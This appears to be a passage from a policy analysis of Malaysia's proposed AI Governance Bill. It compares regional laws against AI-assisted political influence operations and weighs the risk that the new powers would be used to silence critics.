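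The bill would ban any system that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm. The proposals list four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty and the breach of any written law. Only the last is likely to matter for an influence operation, and it makes the ban depend on other statutes. The ban would cover a system meant to stir up racial hostility before an election, because that would break the Election Offences Act. But a prosecutor would have to find a law against artificial views before applying the ban to a system meant to give the Prime Minister a million of them.

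The plan for incident reports could make more difference. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), developers and deployers would have to report misuse and near misses as well as harm, and describe the cause and what they did about it. A new central authority could then investigate and issue directions. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to tell a Malaysian authority about the platform when it discovered the misuse. The regulator would have had a right to an answer, instead of having to write to a foreign company and wait for a reply.

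Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo confirmed the reporting plan on 24 November, but he discussed risks other than election interference. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), he spoke of children becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots and of working with the ministries for health and for women and families. The plan would need a way to refer election cases to the Election Commission or the police. In October, Gobind said the bill would also deal with impersonation and with false information that is hard to trace to anyone, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*.

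The bill's proposed exemption for systems used solely for national defence or security could cause trouble. The operators marketed their platform as defensive cyber intelligence while seeking a government contract. A government customer might claim the exemption for a similar product, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the product was used only for defence or security.

The law may also come too late for the next election. The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026) reports that, on the day Anthropic published its report, Gobind expected to present the bill to parliament by the first quarter of 2027. By October the estimate was early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in December 2024, and it took effect more than a year later. If the AI bill passed in March 2027 and took as long to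 come into force, it would do so in about April 2028, two months after the last possible date for the election.

### What the neighbours do

Singapore has the strongest powers in the region against covert foreign campaigns. Under its Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021, the home affairs minister can order a platform to block whole accounts without showing that each post is false. In July 2024 the government used this power against 95 accounts on five platforms, which it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. The Act counts a foreign company as a foreign principal, so it could apply to a seller in Istanbul even if the customer was Singaporean. It would not apply to an entirely domestic operation, as Anthropic thinks the Kenyan one was.

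A second Singaporean law, from 2024, bans realistic digital fakes that show a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. It applies from when an election is formally called until polls close, and was in force for the general election of May 2025. It wouldn't have covered most of what the Malaysian platform did, because rewritten articles and inflated view counts don't imitate a candidate. During that election, Singapore also had Meta block posts by foreigners, including two politicians from the Malaysian party PAS, under a rule against foreign election advertising. Those politicians posted under their own names, which made them much easier to find than a hidden client.

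The Philippines comes closest to banning the method itself. For the May 2025 midterm elections, its election commission told candidates to register their campaign accounts and disclose their use of AI, and prohibited fake accounts and bots that spread disinformation about candidates. But the ban is of limited use when the commission can't see who runs the accounts, and others brought the two best-known cases of that year to light. In April, Senator Francis Tolentino presented documents that he said showed the Chinese embassy paying a Manila marketing firm to run fake accounts, which the firm denied. In June, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to another Philippine marketing company, which had been producing short comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

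In Indonesia, people who post political messages for pay are known as "buzzers". Election rules require campaigns to register their official accounts, but buzzers can post from unregistered ones. In May 2025, prosecutors named the head of a team called Cyber Army as a suspect for obstructing justice, accusing him of organising about 150 buzzers to discredit corruption investigations. That charge was available only because the campaign concerned criminal cases, and prosecutors would have needed a different one if the buzzers had been praising a candidate.

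### Could these powers silence critics?

Malaysian politicians and journalists similarly concluded from the Anthropic case that the authorities were poorly equipped to handle it. Neow Choo Seong, Barisan Nasional's communications director, called for new laws to cover astroturfing, deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, The Straits Times reported. Koh saw the platform as part of continuing efforts to manipulate the country's information. In November Morden wrote that the stalled inquiry, which followed earlier reports of artificially amplified support, raised questions about whether the authorities could investigate such operations.

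The main objection to new powers is that governments have used existing ones against their critics. In 2021 Malaysian prosecutors charged Heidy Quah, an activist for refugees, under section 233 over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal, the country's second-highest court, ruled that the words "offensive" and "annoy" in the section were unconstitutional, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia navigating the digital landscape the Heidy Quah case* (2025). The ruling concerned an older version of the section, which Parliament had by then amended. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the amendment replaced "offensive" with "grossly offensive" and added explanations of what the section prohibits. Prosecutors still have to decide what counts as grossly offensive.

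Malaysia has also tried a law against false news. Parliament passed the Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, a month before a general election, and police soon used it to investigate the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad. His alliance won, and parliament repealed the Act the following year. Many MPs remained uneasy about such powers. When the lower house voted on the latest changes to the communications law in December 2024, 59 members supported them, 40 opposed them and 122 were absent. Fulcrum's *Will Malaysia's new social media license shield users or curb freedom* takes this as a sign of division even within the governing coalition.

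Supporters of regulation reply that the newer laws have safeguards. Eneng told Malay Mail that platforms can respond before the MCMC issues a formal direction, appeal to a tribunal and then go to court. A committee outside the regulator's control advises it on online safety. The government also says, according to Bernama, that the tougher content rules in section 211 apply only to licensed content providers, not to the general public. Fulcrum reports that the MCMC justified acting on the grounds that platforms had not regulated themselves well enough and that racially charged content had spread widely during the 2022 election.

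These safeguards mostly protect companies. A platform has lawyers and can appeal against an order to remove a post, but the person who wrote the post may never get a hearing, and the platform may find it cheaper to delete the post than to defend it. Appeals also don't help when the government chooses not to act. A minister who can order the removal of fake accounts can also leave up the ones that praise the government, and in the Malaysian case, the one request that Anthropic described was for views in support of the Prime Minister.

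A narrower law could avoid some of this by regulating actions rather than speech. It could make buying or selling networks of fake accounts for political purposes an offence, whatever the accounts post, and let someone who does not answer to a minister decide whether to prosecute. An activist who criticises the police under a pseudonym would not be breaking it, because nobody is paying for a network. Investigators would still have to identify the people behind accounts to tell activists from paid operators, so the law would also need to require court approval for each request for a user's identity.
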